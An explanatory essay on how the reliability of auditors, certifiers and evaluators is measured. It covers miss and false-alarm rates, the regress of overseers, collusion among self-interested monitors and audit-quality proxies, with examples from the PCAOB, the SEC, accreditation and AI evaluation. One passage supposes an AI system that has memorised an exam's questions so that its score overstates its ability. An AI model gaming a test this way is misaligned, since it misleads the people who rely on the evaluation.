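# Measuring the reliability of auditors, certifiers and evaluators

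## Verification chains and the reliability of a verifier

Auditors, certifiers and evaluators all check claims that other people want to rely on but cannot easily check themselves. The claim might be that a company's accounts are accurate, that a kettle is safe, or that an AI system solves 80% of a set of problems. A verifier is a person, organisation or program that checks such a claim and gives a verdict on it. Verifiers help only to the extent that their verdicts are right, and an investor who cannot check a company's accounts is no better able to check the auditor. The usual remedy is to have a second verifier check the first, and sometimes a third check the second. This forms a verification chain, a series of verifiers in which each one checks the one before.

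### Three chains

In the United States, a publicly traded company prepares its own financial statements. An audit firm, which the company hires and pays, examines them and gives an opinion. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to oversee the audit firms. The PCAOB registers the firms, sets the standards for their work, inspects their audits and disciplines firms that break the rules. It is therefore an overseer, meaning a verifier that checks other verifiers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees the PCAOB. It appoints the five board members and approves the board's rules, standards and budget.

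The SEC can also pursue an auditor. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) studied 533 cases of misrepresented financial statements and found that the SEC charged the auditor who had signed off on them in 93 cases (17%). They could not say whether 17% is the right level, because auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case. The figure could reflect the SEC's reluctance to charge auditors, or it could mean that most of the auditors were not at fault.

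In the second chain, a manufacturer sends a kettle to a test laboratory, where technicians measure how hot the handle gets and how much current leaks. A certification body reads the test report, perhaps visits the factory, and issues a certification, which states that the kettle meets a standard. One level up, an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, accredits the laboratory or the certification body by stating that it is competent to do its work.

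The audit chain ends with a government, but this one ends with accreditation bodies evaluating each other. According to the International Accreditation Forum, or IAF (2026), peers assess each accreditation body against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and regional groups support these evaluations and undergo them too. Since 1 January 2026 a single international body, Global ACI, has managed the agreements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. It took over from IAF and from ILAC, the equivalent body for laboratories. UKAS adds that one recognition arrangement now replaces the two old ones.

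In the third chain, an AI developer claims that its system can do, or will refuse to do, something. An evaluation organisation chooses many tasks to test the claim, runs them and reports the result. A grader marks the system's output on each task as right or wrong. The grader may be a person, an answer key, a suite of software tests or another AI model. Who approves the evaluation organisation is much less settled than in the other two chains. It might be a government office, a client, an association of evaluators, the developer who pays for the work, or nobody.

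Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes a scheme for AI agents that hire other AI agents, in which an independent party tests an agent and signs a statement of the result. He acknowledges the objection that the signature only moves the question of trust from the agent to the signer. In response, he suggests that the signer publish a test record that anyone can re-run, and that users compare the signer's statements with how the agents later perform for them. He concedes that some capabilities are hard to reproduce, and that the problem remains for these. The paper offers an argument and no new measurements, but the difficulty is general. If every checker needs a checker, the series never ends. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, traces this regress through mathematics and software.

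### Looking again, and checking the checker

If a certification body doubts a laboratory's report on a kettle, it can check the product again by buying another kettle of the same model and paying a different laboratory to measure it. An accreditation assessor who visits the first laboratory checks the laboratory itself. She reads the calibration records, watches a technician at work and asks about training, and she may never touch a kettle.

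Repeating a check gives a fresh verdict on one case and takes about as much work as the first check. Reviewing the verifier's records and staff training bears on every case the verifier handles, including the thousands that nobody will reopen, but only on the assumption that tidy records and trained staff go with correct verdicts. Repeated checks can also be used to assess the verifier. If someone repeats enough of one laboratory's measurements, and does it better than the laboratory did, comparing the results gives an estimate of how often the laboratory is wrong.

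PCAOB inspections mostly assess the auditor's work. The closely watched Part I.A finding means that an audit firm had not gathered enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts themselves may still be correct. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, reviewed the latest figures for the four largest firms in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Inspectors made such findings in 26% of the audits they examined in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the last three rounds.

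Kramer puts the odds of the overall drop in the deficiency rate from 2024 to 2025 arising by chance at 1 in 14,000, using a calculation that an AI model made and he checked. This makes chance an unlikely explanation and leaves two others, better audits and more lenient inspections. He leans towards lenient inspections because the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and because the four reports were approved on dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's were all approved on the same date. He admits that this is speculation about a process that the law keeps confidential. The overseer is itself a verifier with its own error rates, so the deficiency rate depends on both how many audits are deficient and how readily inspectors call them deficient, and the rate alone cannot show which of the two changed.

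### Detection, misses and false alarms

Three rates describe how a verifier performs on a given kind of case. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that it flags as faulty. The miss rate is the share of faulty cases that it passes, so it equals one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. A fourth quantity, the base rate, describes the cases themselves and is the share of all cases that are faulty before anyone checks them.

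In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 50 are faulty, a base rate of 5%. The verifier has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flags | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The verifier catches 40 faulty claims and misses 10. It also flags 95 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Of the 865 claims it passes, only the 10 it missed are faulty, so for someone who relies on a pass, the check reduces the risk of accepting a faulty claim from 5% to 1.2%.

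With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of passed claims that are faulty is

*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

The result of this formula depends heavily on the base rate. If the same verifier checks 1,000 claims of which 200 are faulty, it passes 760, including 40 of the faulty ones, so 5.3% of its passes are faulty even though its skill has not changed. A verifier in an honest trade will therefore look better than an equally good verifier in a dishonest one if they are judged only by the faulty claims they pass.

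Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The verifier in the table gives the right verdict on 895 claims out of 1,000, but a verifier who passed every claim without reading it would be right on 950.

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes auditors in much the same terms. It equates an auditor's credibility with the statistical power of the auditor's tests, which is the chance of finding an error that is there (the detection rate). An investor starts with an estimate of how likely the accounts are to contain a material error and revises it on learning who the auditor is. The step from 5% to 1.2% is a revision of this kind.

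But the investor in their model needs to know the detection rate, and outsiders see only the bottom row of the table: 135 flags and 865 passes. To fill in the other rows, someone must establish the correct verdict on at least some of the claims independently of the verifier under test. False alarms tend to come to light because the people wrongly flagged complain. The ten misses are harder to find because they look just like the 855 sound claims that also passed.

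Auditors can miss a problem without anyone doing anything wrong, because they work from samples. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines sampling as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" in an account. If 10 out of 1,000 invoices are false and an auditor examines 100 at random, even an auditor who recognises and reports every false invoice they examine has about a 35% chance of missing the problem, because the sample may contain none of the false ones.

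### Competence and candour

A verifier can also miss a fault by seeing it and keeping quiet. The standard definition of audit quality allows for this. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as a joint probability, as the market assesses it: the probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. A joint probability splits into two factors:

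P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

The first factor is competence and the second is candour. Where a fault exists, their product is the detection rate.

A laboratory has complete candour but only 50% competence if its technicians record everything they find but their meter is too coarse to register half of the dangerous kettles. An audit partner has complete competence but only 50% candour if he spots every case of revenue booked too early but lets half of them go because the clients are valuable to his firm. Both have a detection rate of 50%, so a tally of caught and missed faults would show no difference between them, but they need different remedies. A better meter would fix the laboratory's problem, while better training would not make the partner report more of what he finds.

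The partner's candour is also likely to depend on the stakes, whereas a coarse meter is equally coarse whoever made the kettle. The partner may report everything at small clients but withhold findings at the biggest one, so a detection rate measured on small clients may be a poor guide to the client that matters most.

DeAngelo thought that large audit firms would be more candid than small ones. As Simunic and Stein retell her argument, an auditor bids low to win a client and earns the money back in later years, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. But an auditor caught covering for one client may lose the others, and a firm with many clients has more to lose. Its expected earnings from them work like a bond that it forfeits for cheating. Simunic and Stein objected that the argument requires auditing a client to get cheaper with practice, which nobody had demonstrated,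 and that the link between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a breach was very vague. The second objection is stronger, because fear of losing clients is a good reason for a firm to report what it has found but a weaker reason to expect it to be good at finding problems, unless the fear also makes it spend more on looking.

DeAngelo's definition does not account for false alarms. An auditor that reported a breach at every client would catch every real breach and score very well on this measure, but its opinions would be useless. Reliability therefore requires both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate.

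### Properties that pass for reliability

Specialists in testing use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean that a procedure gives the same answer when someone repeats it. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, applies this meaning to AI tests. It opens with a ranking of ten unchanged language models that shifts overnight because a colleague re-ran the test with a slightly different prompt, random seed or set of annotators. A test that unstable cannot support fine comparisons. But a stable test can still be wrong, like the chapter's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. An AI grader that favours whichever of two answers comes first has the same problem. It picks the same answer whenever someone repeats the comparison in the same order, so the spread of its verdicts does not reveal the bias.

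Validity concerns whether a test bears on the claim people take it to support. Suppose an AI system has memorised the questions of a mathematics exam, and a grader marks all its answers without error. Reading the score as a sign of mathematical ability would still be a serious mistake. An error rate is always for a particular claim, here "this answer is right", and a verifier can make no errors on that claim while its users care about a different one.

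Agreement between verifiers is often evidence that they are right, but it is weak evidence when they have the same blind spots. Mittal points out that AI agents built from the same data and given the same prompts often make identical mistakes on identical tasks, so a large majority of them may back a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. Conversely, if one inspector in a team of ten keeps flagging a type of weld that the other nine pass, that inspector will have the worst agreement score but may be the only one who has noticed a real defect.

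An auditor's reputation forms slowly and is based largely on the wrong evidence. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, studied how audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit, choose an auditor. Committees gave about as much weight to how well the auditor communicates as to the accuracy of its opinions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the twenty committee members interviewed, nineteen called audit quality in the market strong. Committee members work closely with auditors, but they mostly observe the auditors' manner. If 5% of clients have faulty accounts, an auditor with a 20% miss rate lets through one faulty set per hundred clients, and an auditor with a 40% miss rate lets through two. A director who sits on three or four boards cannot tell these auditors apart from experience. This matters for DeAngelo's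 definition, which refers to the market's assessment. Taken literally, it describes what investors believe about an auditor, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Auditors can also be judged by their compliance with procedure. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) cites a survey in which individual investors judged an audit by the auditor's competence, while audit professionals judged it by compliance with auditing standards. Compliance is a useful measure because procedure is the part of the work that an outsider can inspect, but it does not show whether the verdict was correct. Inspectors who read files will clear an auditor who drew a proper sample of 100 invoices and missed the false ones. They will mark down an auditor who skipped the sample and signed off on accounts that happened to be correct.

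### When a second look helps

If a second verifier as good as the first checks the 50 faulty claims from the table, and the two make their errors independently, their miss rates multiply to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two faulty claims then get past both verifiers, compared with 10 past the first alone. A third such verifier would lower the miss rate to 0.8%, or fewer than one of the 50 claims on average. Yampolskiy reports that mathematicians reason similarly, with confidence in a proof growing as more people check it independently, and also reports the worry that all of them could have made a mistake.

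The calculation stands or falls with the word "independently". What always holds is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two verifiers each detect 80% of false claims, and the ten that the first misses all rest on forged bank letters. If the second also accepts forged bank letters, all ten get through and the second check adds nothing. If the second misses half of the ten, five get through, two and a half times the two predicted by multiplying the verifiers' miss rates. Knowing each verifier's miss rate is therefore not enough to know how many false claims the pair will miss.

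Adding a second verifier can also increase false alarms. If a flag from either verifier counts, and their false alarms are independent, the combined false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%, or about 180 of the 950 sound claims. Requiring both to flag a claim cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the pair then catches only 32 of the 50 faulty claims, fewer than one verifier alone.

When agents pass work along and nobody checks it, their success rates multiply, so each added agent can make the final answer less reliable. In Mittal's example, one AI agent hands part of a contract review to another, which hands part of that to a third. If each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time, because every step has to succeed. This figure also assumes that errors are independent. If the three agents failed on exactly the same contracts, the final answer would be right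 85% of the time. Shared errors therefore make an unchecked chain more reliable than the multiplied figure, although they make a second check less useful.

This arithmetic does not apply to a layer that only checks the verifier below it. According to figures from CLS Blue Sky Blog, PCAOB inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in a round, checking whether the auditor had enough evidence. The SEC supervises the PCAOB. For most companies, only the auditor had checked the accounts, though an investor who sees three bodies in the chain may assume that all three had.

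## Why a chain ends and why its last verifier is seldom measured

An investor who learns that only the auditor checked the accounts can still take some comfort from the PCAOB and the SEC, which stand above the auditor. How much comfort depends on how well those overseers do their own work, and somebody would have to check that as well. Written out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if someone has established that the verifier is reliable.
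2. Only another verifier can establish that.
3. Every chain contains a limited number of verifiers.
4. So nobody has established that the last verifier in a chain is reliable.

If the argument works, the last verifier's verdicts deserve no trust, including its finding that the verifier below it is sound. The same doubt then applies to each verifier further down, and finally to the certificate on the kettle. Hardly anyone believes that every certificate is worthless, so at least one step in the argument is probably too strong.

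In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced this worry to the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard because he cannot trust the guards either. Plato was more hopeful. A character in his *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz agreed with Juvenal that guards for the guards soon run out, "since an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he also observed that people enforce many rules tolerably well, and he looked for ways they do it.

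### Trust without proof

People trust their eyes, memory and reasoning before testing them, and can test them only by using them. The demand for established reliability therefore cannot apply to every source, because if it did, nobody would be entitled to believe anything, including the argument above.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), a paper on whether a source can be used to establish its own reliability, suggests that a person may use her own faculties without first having reason to think them reliable, but needs such a reason before she believes a fuel gauge or another person's word. Barnett argues at length for the rule about outside sources but only sketches the exemption for one's own faculties. Auditors, certifiers and evaluators are outside sources for everyone who relies on them, so the exemption does not apply to them.

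Barnett argues for the rule with the example of Roxanne, a driver who has no idea whether her fuel gauge works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes it, compares the reading with her belief that the tank is full, and counts one correct reading. After ten such days she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has plainly learned nothing about the gauge, but her reasoning is hard to fault if she was right to believe each reading. A gauge that picked at random among five readings would be correct ten days in a row only about once in ten million tries, so anyone who believes all ten readings can hardly stay undecided about the gauge. Barnett concludes that Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed a gauge she had no reason to trust.

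Trust also comes in degrees, so the regress argument sets too strict a standard. A source's word can count for something even when nobody has established that the source is reliable. Barnett defines a source's expected reliability as the average of its possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between two answers, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If nothing else favours either answer and the source has no bias towards one of them, a listener should be 75% confident in what it reports.

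The same reasoning applies to the verifier from the 1,000-claim table. Suppose a user thinks the verifier is equally likely to be as good as the table shows or to pass every claim unread. A diligent verifier would pass 865 claims, 10 of them faulty, and one that reads nothing would pass all 1,000, 50 of them faulty. Together, the two cases give 60 faulty claims in 1,865 passes, so for this user a pass lowers the risk that a claim is faulty from 5% to 3.2%. For someone who knows the verifier is diligent, the risk falls to 1.2%. A well-founded estimate of the verifier's reliability is therefore enough for moderate trust, but it must rest on evidence other than the verifier's own verdicts, and such evidence is scarce for the last verifier in a chain.

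Hurwicz's answer to Juvenal relied partly on character. He used the word "intervenors" for guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to restrain the guardians below them. He thought such people "rare, but not non-existent", and noted that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges from among them. Somebody still has to decide who is an intervenor, and that decision is also a verdict. Good character also doesn't guarantee competence. An honest accreditation assessor who does not understand how a laboratory calibrates its meters will report everything she finds but still miss a fault in the calibration.

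### A verifier's word about itself

Barnett calls Roxanne's procedure bootstrapping. Roxanne checks the gauge's readings against those same readings, so the gauge passes whatever it shows. A certification body would be bootstrapping if it announced that none of the 10,000 kettles it had certified was dangerous, and its only evidence was its own certificates. It could present the same evidence if it had issued the certificates without testing a single kettle.

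A different procedure is to ask a source directly whether it is reliable, which Barnett calls self-verification. His example, borrowed from a family of logic puzzles, is an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The question has some value because the islander could answer "no", which would show that he is not a knight.

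If a visitor to an island of 50 knights and 50 fools asks each islander whether he is a knight, all the knights say yes, and so do about 25 of the fools. A yes therefore raises the visitor's confidence that an islander is a knight from one half to two-thirds. If the same islander had instead vouched for a stranger who was equally likely to be a knight or a fool, the visitor could have been 75% confident that the stranger was a knight. The islander's word about himself is worth less because the only mistake a fool can make about himself is to call himself a knight. A "no" would show that the islander is a fool, since no knight ever gives that answer.

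The method fails when there are knaves. On an island with 30 knights, 30 fools and 30 knaves, all the knights, all the knaves and about half the fools say yes. Of those who say yes, 40% are knights, 40% are knaves and 20% are fools. The question lowers the share of fools but leaves knights and knaves equally likely, so the expected reliability of an islander who says yes is still 50%.

A verifier's report on its own reliability is therefore informative to the extent that a bad verifier would have reported something else. A laboratory that measures a reference sample every morning and publishes the readings gives useful evidence about its meter, because an erratic meter would produce visibly wrong readings on some mornings. An audit firm's statement that it never hides a finding to please a large client is very weak evidence, because a firm that hid findings would issue the same statement.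 Self-reports can therefore provide some evidence of competence where nobody doubts the verifier's candour, but they can hardly ever establish that candour.

### Outcomes in place of verifiers

Roxanne could also drive until the engine stops. If the gauge then reads "half full", she knows it is wrong without consulting a second gauge. We can score verdicts against events in the same way, for example when a certified kettle gives someone a shock or a company with a clean audit opinion turns out to have no money in the bank. Somebody has to interpret the event, but this is often much easier than the original check. Anyone can notice a shock from a kettle, even if only an expert could have found the weak joint in its wiring.

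Hurwicz gave an example in which ordinary people notice when enforcement fails. Suppose the officials who enforce a law protecting citizens from dangerous people are corrupt, and so are their supervisors. If the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them, and that threat gives the supervisors a reason to make the officials do their job. The chain of guardians then ends with the voters, who need no one to keep them honest because they are the ones who suffer when it fails.

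This works to the extent that people can see the harm and trace it to its source. Residents notice when burglaries go up, but not when audit inspectors become more lenient. They cannot infer leniency from a bankruptcy, because companies with accurate accounts also go bankrupt. To find out whether the auditor missed something, an investigator, who is another verifier, has to go back through the books.

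In Hurwicz's other case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting helped their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought self-interest was enough to explain it. It also removed the need for a trustworthy witness inside the agency, because the organisers knew what an honest official should do in the situation they had created.

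### Guards in a circle

A chain can avoid having a last verifier by forming a circle. In Hurwicz's version, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three guards are enough for each to be watched. Hurwicz said the circle succeeds if "watching" means successfully producing truthful behaviour. That condition assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to prove, because the circle itself gives no reason to think that each guard's watching works.

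Barnett's islanders provide a way to estimate how much mutual vouching proves. Suppose three of them stand in a circle, each equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and each vouches for the next. A knight vouches only for another knight, so either all three are knights or all three are fools. These two possibilities were equally likely before anyone vouched. Three knights would certainly all vouch, while three fools answering at random would all vouch one time in eight. The probability that all three are knights is therefore 8/9, compared with 2/3 for a single islander who vouches for himself.

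But this figure depends on the fools sometimes objecting. If they vouch for everyone, or if knaves replace them, the probability drops back to one half. Accreditation bodies face this problem because they evaluate one another. A clean set of peer reports is good evidence only if a poor evaluator would quite often have written a critical report.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects to the circle because of its incentives. Each guard has indirect power over the guard who watches him, which makes it easy for them to collude. He adds that monitors in practice are seldom accountable to the people they monitor, even indirectly, and that collusion among enforcers is well documented. He cites the findings of the Knapp and Mollen commissions, which investigated police corruption in New York City.

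### Monitors who can take bribes

Hurwicz feared that the supply of guardians would run out. Strulovici assumes an endless chain of them and examines whether purely self-interested monitors would then keep one another honest.

In the model, someone first decides whether to commit a crime. A monitor then either investigates, at a cost *c*, or shirks at no cost. If there was a crime, an investigation uncovers it with probability λ, the monitor's detection rate. He then announces either that he found nothing, which ends the game, or that the suspect is guilty. He can make an accusation without evidence, which counts as wrongdoing in the model even if the suspect is guilty. Each accusation brings in a new monitor, who can investigate whether the accuser had evidence and can accuse him in turn.

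Every accuser collects a reward, and everyone who stands accused pays a fine. Neighbours in the line can also strike private deals. A monitor who discovers that his predecessor invented an accusation can offer to bury the discovery for a bribe. Suppose the reward for exposing the predecessor is 5 and the predecessor's fine would be 6. If the predecessor pays 5.5 for silence, the monitor gets half a unit more than the reward and the predecessor loses half a unit less than the fine. The two can always find a price like this when the reward is smaller than the fine. To rule it out, the reward must satisfy

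*R*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁ + α*P*ₙ,

where *R*ₙ is the reward of monitor *n*, *P*ₙ₋₁ is his predecessor's fine, and α is the probability that the next monitor will wrongfully accuse monitor *n*, who would then pay the fine *P*ₙ. Strulovici concentrates on cases that meet this condition. Where it fails, monitors sell every true discovery, and any accusation that reaches the public is a fabrication.

Large rewards prevent bribery but also make it profitable to invent accusations. Let *q* be the probability that the next monitor accuses someone who has invented one. Inventing pays unless *R*ₙ ≤ *qP*ₙ, so the fine must be larger than the reward whenever *q* is below 1. But the next monitor's reward has to be at least as large as that fine, or he will take a bribe. Together these requirements give

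*R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ ≥ *R*ₙ / *q*.

Every reward must therefore be larger than the one before it.

The remaining question is how far *q* falls short of 1. A monitor who investigates honestly pays *c*, and what he gets for it is a lower risk of exposure by the next monitor. Strulovici shows that this is worth paying for only if the next monitor investigates honestly with a probability of at least *c*/*M*, where *M* is the largest reward available. A share 1 − λ of those investigations fails to catch an inventor. Rewards must then grow each round by at least the factor

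*G* = 1 / (1 − (1 − λ)*c*/*M*).

With a detection probability of 0.8, a cost of 1 and a maximum reward of 10, the next monitor investigates honestly at least one time in ten and fails in one-fifth of those cases, so an inventor escapes at least 2% of the time. *G* is then 1/0.98, so rewards grow by at least 2% a round. A reward that starts at 1 passes the limit of 10 after about 114 rounds. Raising the limit to 100 increases this to about 2,300 rounds. If the limit stays at 10 but the detection probability falls to 0.5, the reward passes the limit at round 45.

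No real institution has 114 levels of oversight, but in the model a failure at a distant level removes the incentive to investigate at every level before it. Once a monitor's announcement no longer depends on what the previous monitor did, the previous monitor has no reason to pay for an investigation, and either closes the case or accuses without investigating. The monitor before him then has no reason to investigate either, and so on back to the first. Strulovici's theorem is that if detection is imperfect and rewards have an upper limit, no monitor investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without bribery. Lengthening the chain therefore does not help, even if it never ends. A chain of three self-interested monitors fails even sooner, because nobody checks the third.

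The result holds only if nobody has ethical motives. If one monitor investigates and reports because he thinks it right, the monitor before him faces a real risk of exposure, and the unravelling stops there. Strulovici concludes that institutions need people who behave ethically. This puts him closer to Hurwicz and his intervenors than their disagreement about circles might suggest.

The need for ever larger rewards also depends on neighbours in the chain being able to pay each other. If a monitor cannot tell who will check him, or has no safe way to hand over money, his checker's reward no longer has to match his fine. Strulovici remarks that using two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder. With perfect detection the growth factor is 1, so fixed rewards can be enough. The economist David Rahman has designed a contract that gives a single monitor a reason to look, though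 Strulovici considers it vulnerable to corruption between the person who hires the monitor and the person being monitored.

The basic model fits auditing awkwardly because it rechecks only accusations, while the worrying verdict in auditing is a pass. Strulovici sketches an extension in which every monitor is checked, whether or not he makes an accusation. The impossibility result then needs the stronger assumption that the probability of detecting a false accusation and the probability of detecting a monitor who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 1. If both are 0.8, they add up to 1.6 and the result does not apply. But an inspector who reads an audit file may have a low chance of noticing a finding that the auditor kept out of it. How far the theorem covers real oversight therefore depends on overseers' detection rates, which are seldom known.

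### Misses leave no trace

The last verifier would be hard to measure even if everyone were honest. The verifier from the 1,000-claim table passed 865 claims, 10 of which were faulty. Suppose an overseer tests this verifier by re-examining 50 of those passes, picked at random, and makes no mistakes. There is about a 55% chance that she finds no faulty claims.

A clean sample is also quite likely for much worse verifiers. The table below gives the chance of a clean sample for three verifiers who each face the same 1,000 claims, 50 of them faulty. The two who read the claims both have a 10% false-alarm rate.

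| Verifier | Claims passed | Faulty claims among them | Chance that a sample of 50 passes is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of faulty claims | 865 | 10 | 55% |
| Misses 40% of faulty claims | 875 | 20 | 30% |
| Passes everything unread | 1,000 | 50 | 7% |

If the overseer initially thought miss rates of 20% and 40% equally likely, a clean sample would make her only about 64% confident that the verifier's rate was 20%. She would have to re-examine 223 claims, more than a quarter of those the verifier passed, to have a 95% chance of catching even one of the 10 faulty passes. Catching one would prove that the verifier makes mistakes but would not give a usable estimate of how many.

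All of this assumes a perfect overseer. If she misses a fifth of the faults in front of her, the chance that she reports none rises from 55% to about 62%.

Reliability is harder to estimate towards the top of a chain because there are fewer verifiers and fewer decisions to measure. There are thousands of audits but only a handful of large audit firms, and one board, the PCAOB, inspects them. Measuring the reliability of its inspectors would require re-inspecting audits they had cleared, and a round of inspections covers only 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. A single commission oversees the board. It makes few decisions about the quality of inspections, and no other body decides the same cases, so nobody can compare its error rate with another's.

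Waiting for outcomes does not solve the problem either, because most faulty passes do no visible damage for a long time, and some never do. By the time a fraud comes to light, the audit firm may have replaced the staff and methods that missed it, so the discovery may not reflect the firm's current reliability. The misses that surface are also unrepresentative, because investigators are drawn to companies that collapse. If a company overstates its profits and then has three good years, the overstatement may never be discovered, and its auditor's miss is then recorded as a correct pass.

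Outsiders cannot easily supply the missing measurement because they do not have the files. An auditor's working papers normally stay with the firm, a laboratory's report goes to the manufacturer that paid for it, and the law keeps much of the PCAOB's inspection process confidential. There are decent reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets and encouraging companies to speak freely to their auditors. But as a result, only the verifier and its overseer could re-examine 223 passes, and a high miss rate would embarrass both.

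### What overseers answer for

The SEC can review the PCAOB's budget, rules and standards because they exist on paper. The board can likewise show that it kept within its budget, completed the planned inspections and followed its own procedures. A missed fault produces no document, so an overseer that has to account for its work tends to report on the parts that are documented.

The accounting scholar Michael Power built a general theory around this tendency. In *The Audit Society*, he argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching, the environment and other fields, and that people expected more of these audits than the audits could deliver. A summary of his research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes organisations that created numerical measures of performance to become auditable.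 Value-for-money audits, for instance, were supposed to examine whether public policies worked, but they tended to examine outputs and cost-efficiency, which are easier to measure. An overseer makes the same substitution when it reports the number and cost of its inspections rather than whether they worked.

Power also thought that auditors had shifted from examining an organisation's activities to examining its system for controlling them. In oversight, this means an inspector reviews an audit firm's quality-control system instead of its opinions, and so does not find out how often the opinions are wrong.

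According to an article in The Independent, auditing as a discipline is largely invulnerable to its own failures, although many people assume it is subject to scrutiny. After the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed, few people questioned the role of auditing itself.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, attacked the 1994 essay in which Power set out the theory. She complained that he refused to define "audit", which let him treat financial, medical and environmental audits as one phenomenon. By that standard, she pointed out, a personal trainer's "training audit" of a client's muscles would count too. She also thought he had left out the people who would benefit from better audits, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Rules can have uses beyond giving auditors something to check.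 British product standards, for example, help to identify electrical goods that could electrocute people.

The point about product standards counts strongly against Power's picture of auditing as a ritual that produces comfort. A laboratory that measures the current leaking from a kettle learns something about the kettle, even if the certificate also provides comfort. Power later took a more moderate line. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he offered a model of why auditing persists and grows, and held that auditing does not inherently undermine value and may even add to it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answered his critics with a model of how audit trails shape organisations.

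Power is more convincing on whether anyone can tell a good auditor from a bad one. The 1994 essay claims that "audit success or failure is never a public fact". "Never" is too strong, since Maltby's own paper contains a counterexample in Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that broke up after it failed to detect the fraud at the energy company Enron. But Enron was one miss, and calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how many other faulty accounts Andersen examined and how many of those it caught. Without the same figures for Andersen's competitors, nobody can tell from the scandal whether the firm was worse than they were or merely unluckier in its clients. The creditors and employees Maltby had in mind would benefit from such figures, but each has only a small stake in any one auditor's error rate, and none has access to the files.

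## How the quality of financial audits is measured

Nobody can calculate an audit firm's miss rate, because nobody has a list of the faulty accounts that the firm passed. Accounting researchers instead look for signs of good or bad auditing in public data, and regulators read a selection of the auditors' files.

### What an audit opinion claims

American auditors use standard wording to state their opinion that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results under the accounting rules. An error is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not a guarantee. At most larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts.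 Neither opinion covers whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

Nearly all opinions on listed companies' accounts are clean and use the same words, so a careful auditor's opinion looks the same as a careless one's. The faults an auditor catches seldom leave a public trace. If an auditor discovers that a client has booked $40 million of sales too early, the client will usually correct the accounts before publishing them, and the auditor will then give a clean opinion. Outsiders seldom see which faults an auditor caught or missed, whereas in the 1,000-claim table each detected fault appeared as a flag.

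The auditor's contribution is also hard to separate from the company's. Honest managers with a good finance department will publish accurate accounts whoever audits them. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, therefore defined audit quality as the assurance an auditor adds that the accounts faithfully reflect the company's economics, given the company's reporting system and innate characteristics. This is broader than DeAngelo's definition, the chance that an auditor discovers and reports a breach, because accounts can follow every rule and still mislead. But it is no easier to observe, so researchers use proxies.

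### Traces in public data

Restatements are the most direct proxy for audit quality. When a company withdraws its published accounts and corrects a material error, the auditor's clean opinion on the original accounts was wrong. The auditor may still have done a decent job, since a good forgery can fool a competent person, but many restatements among an audit firm's clients are reason to question its work.

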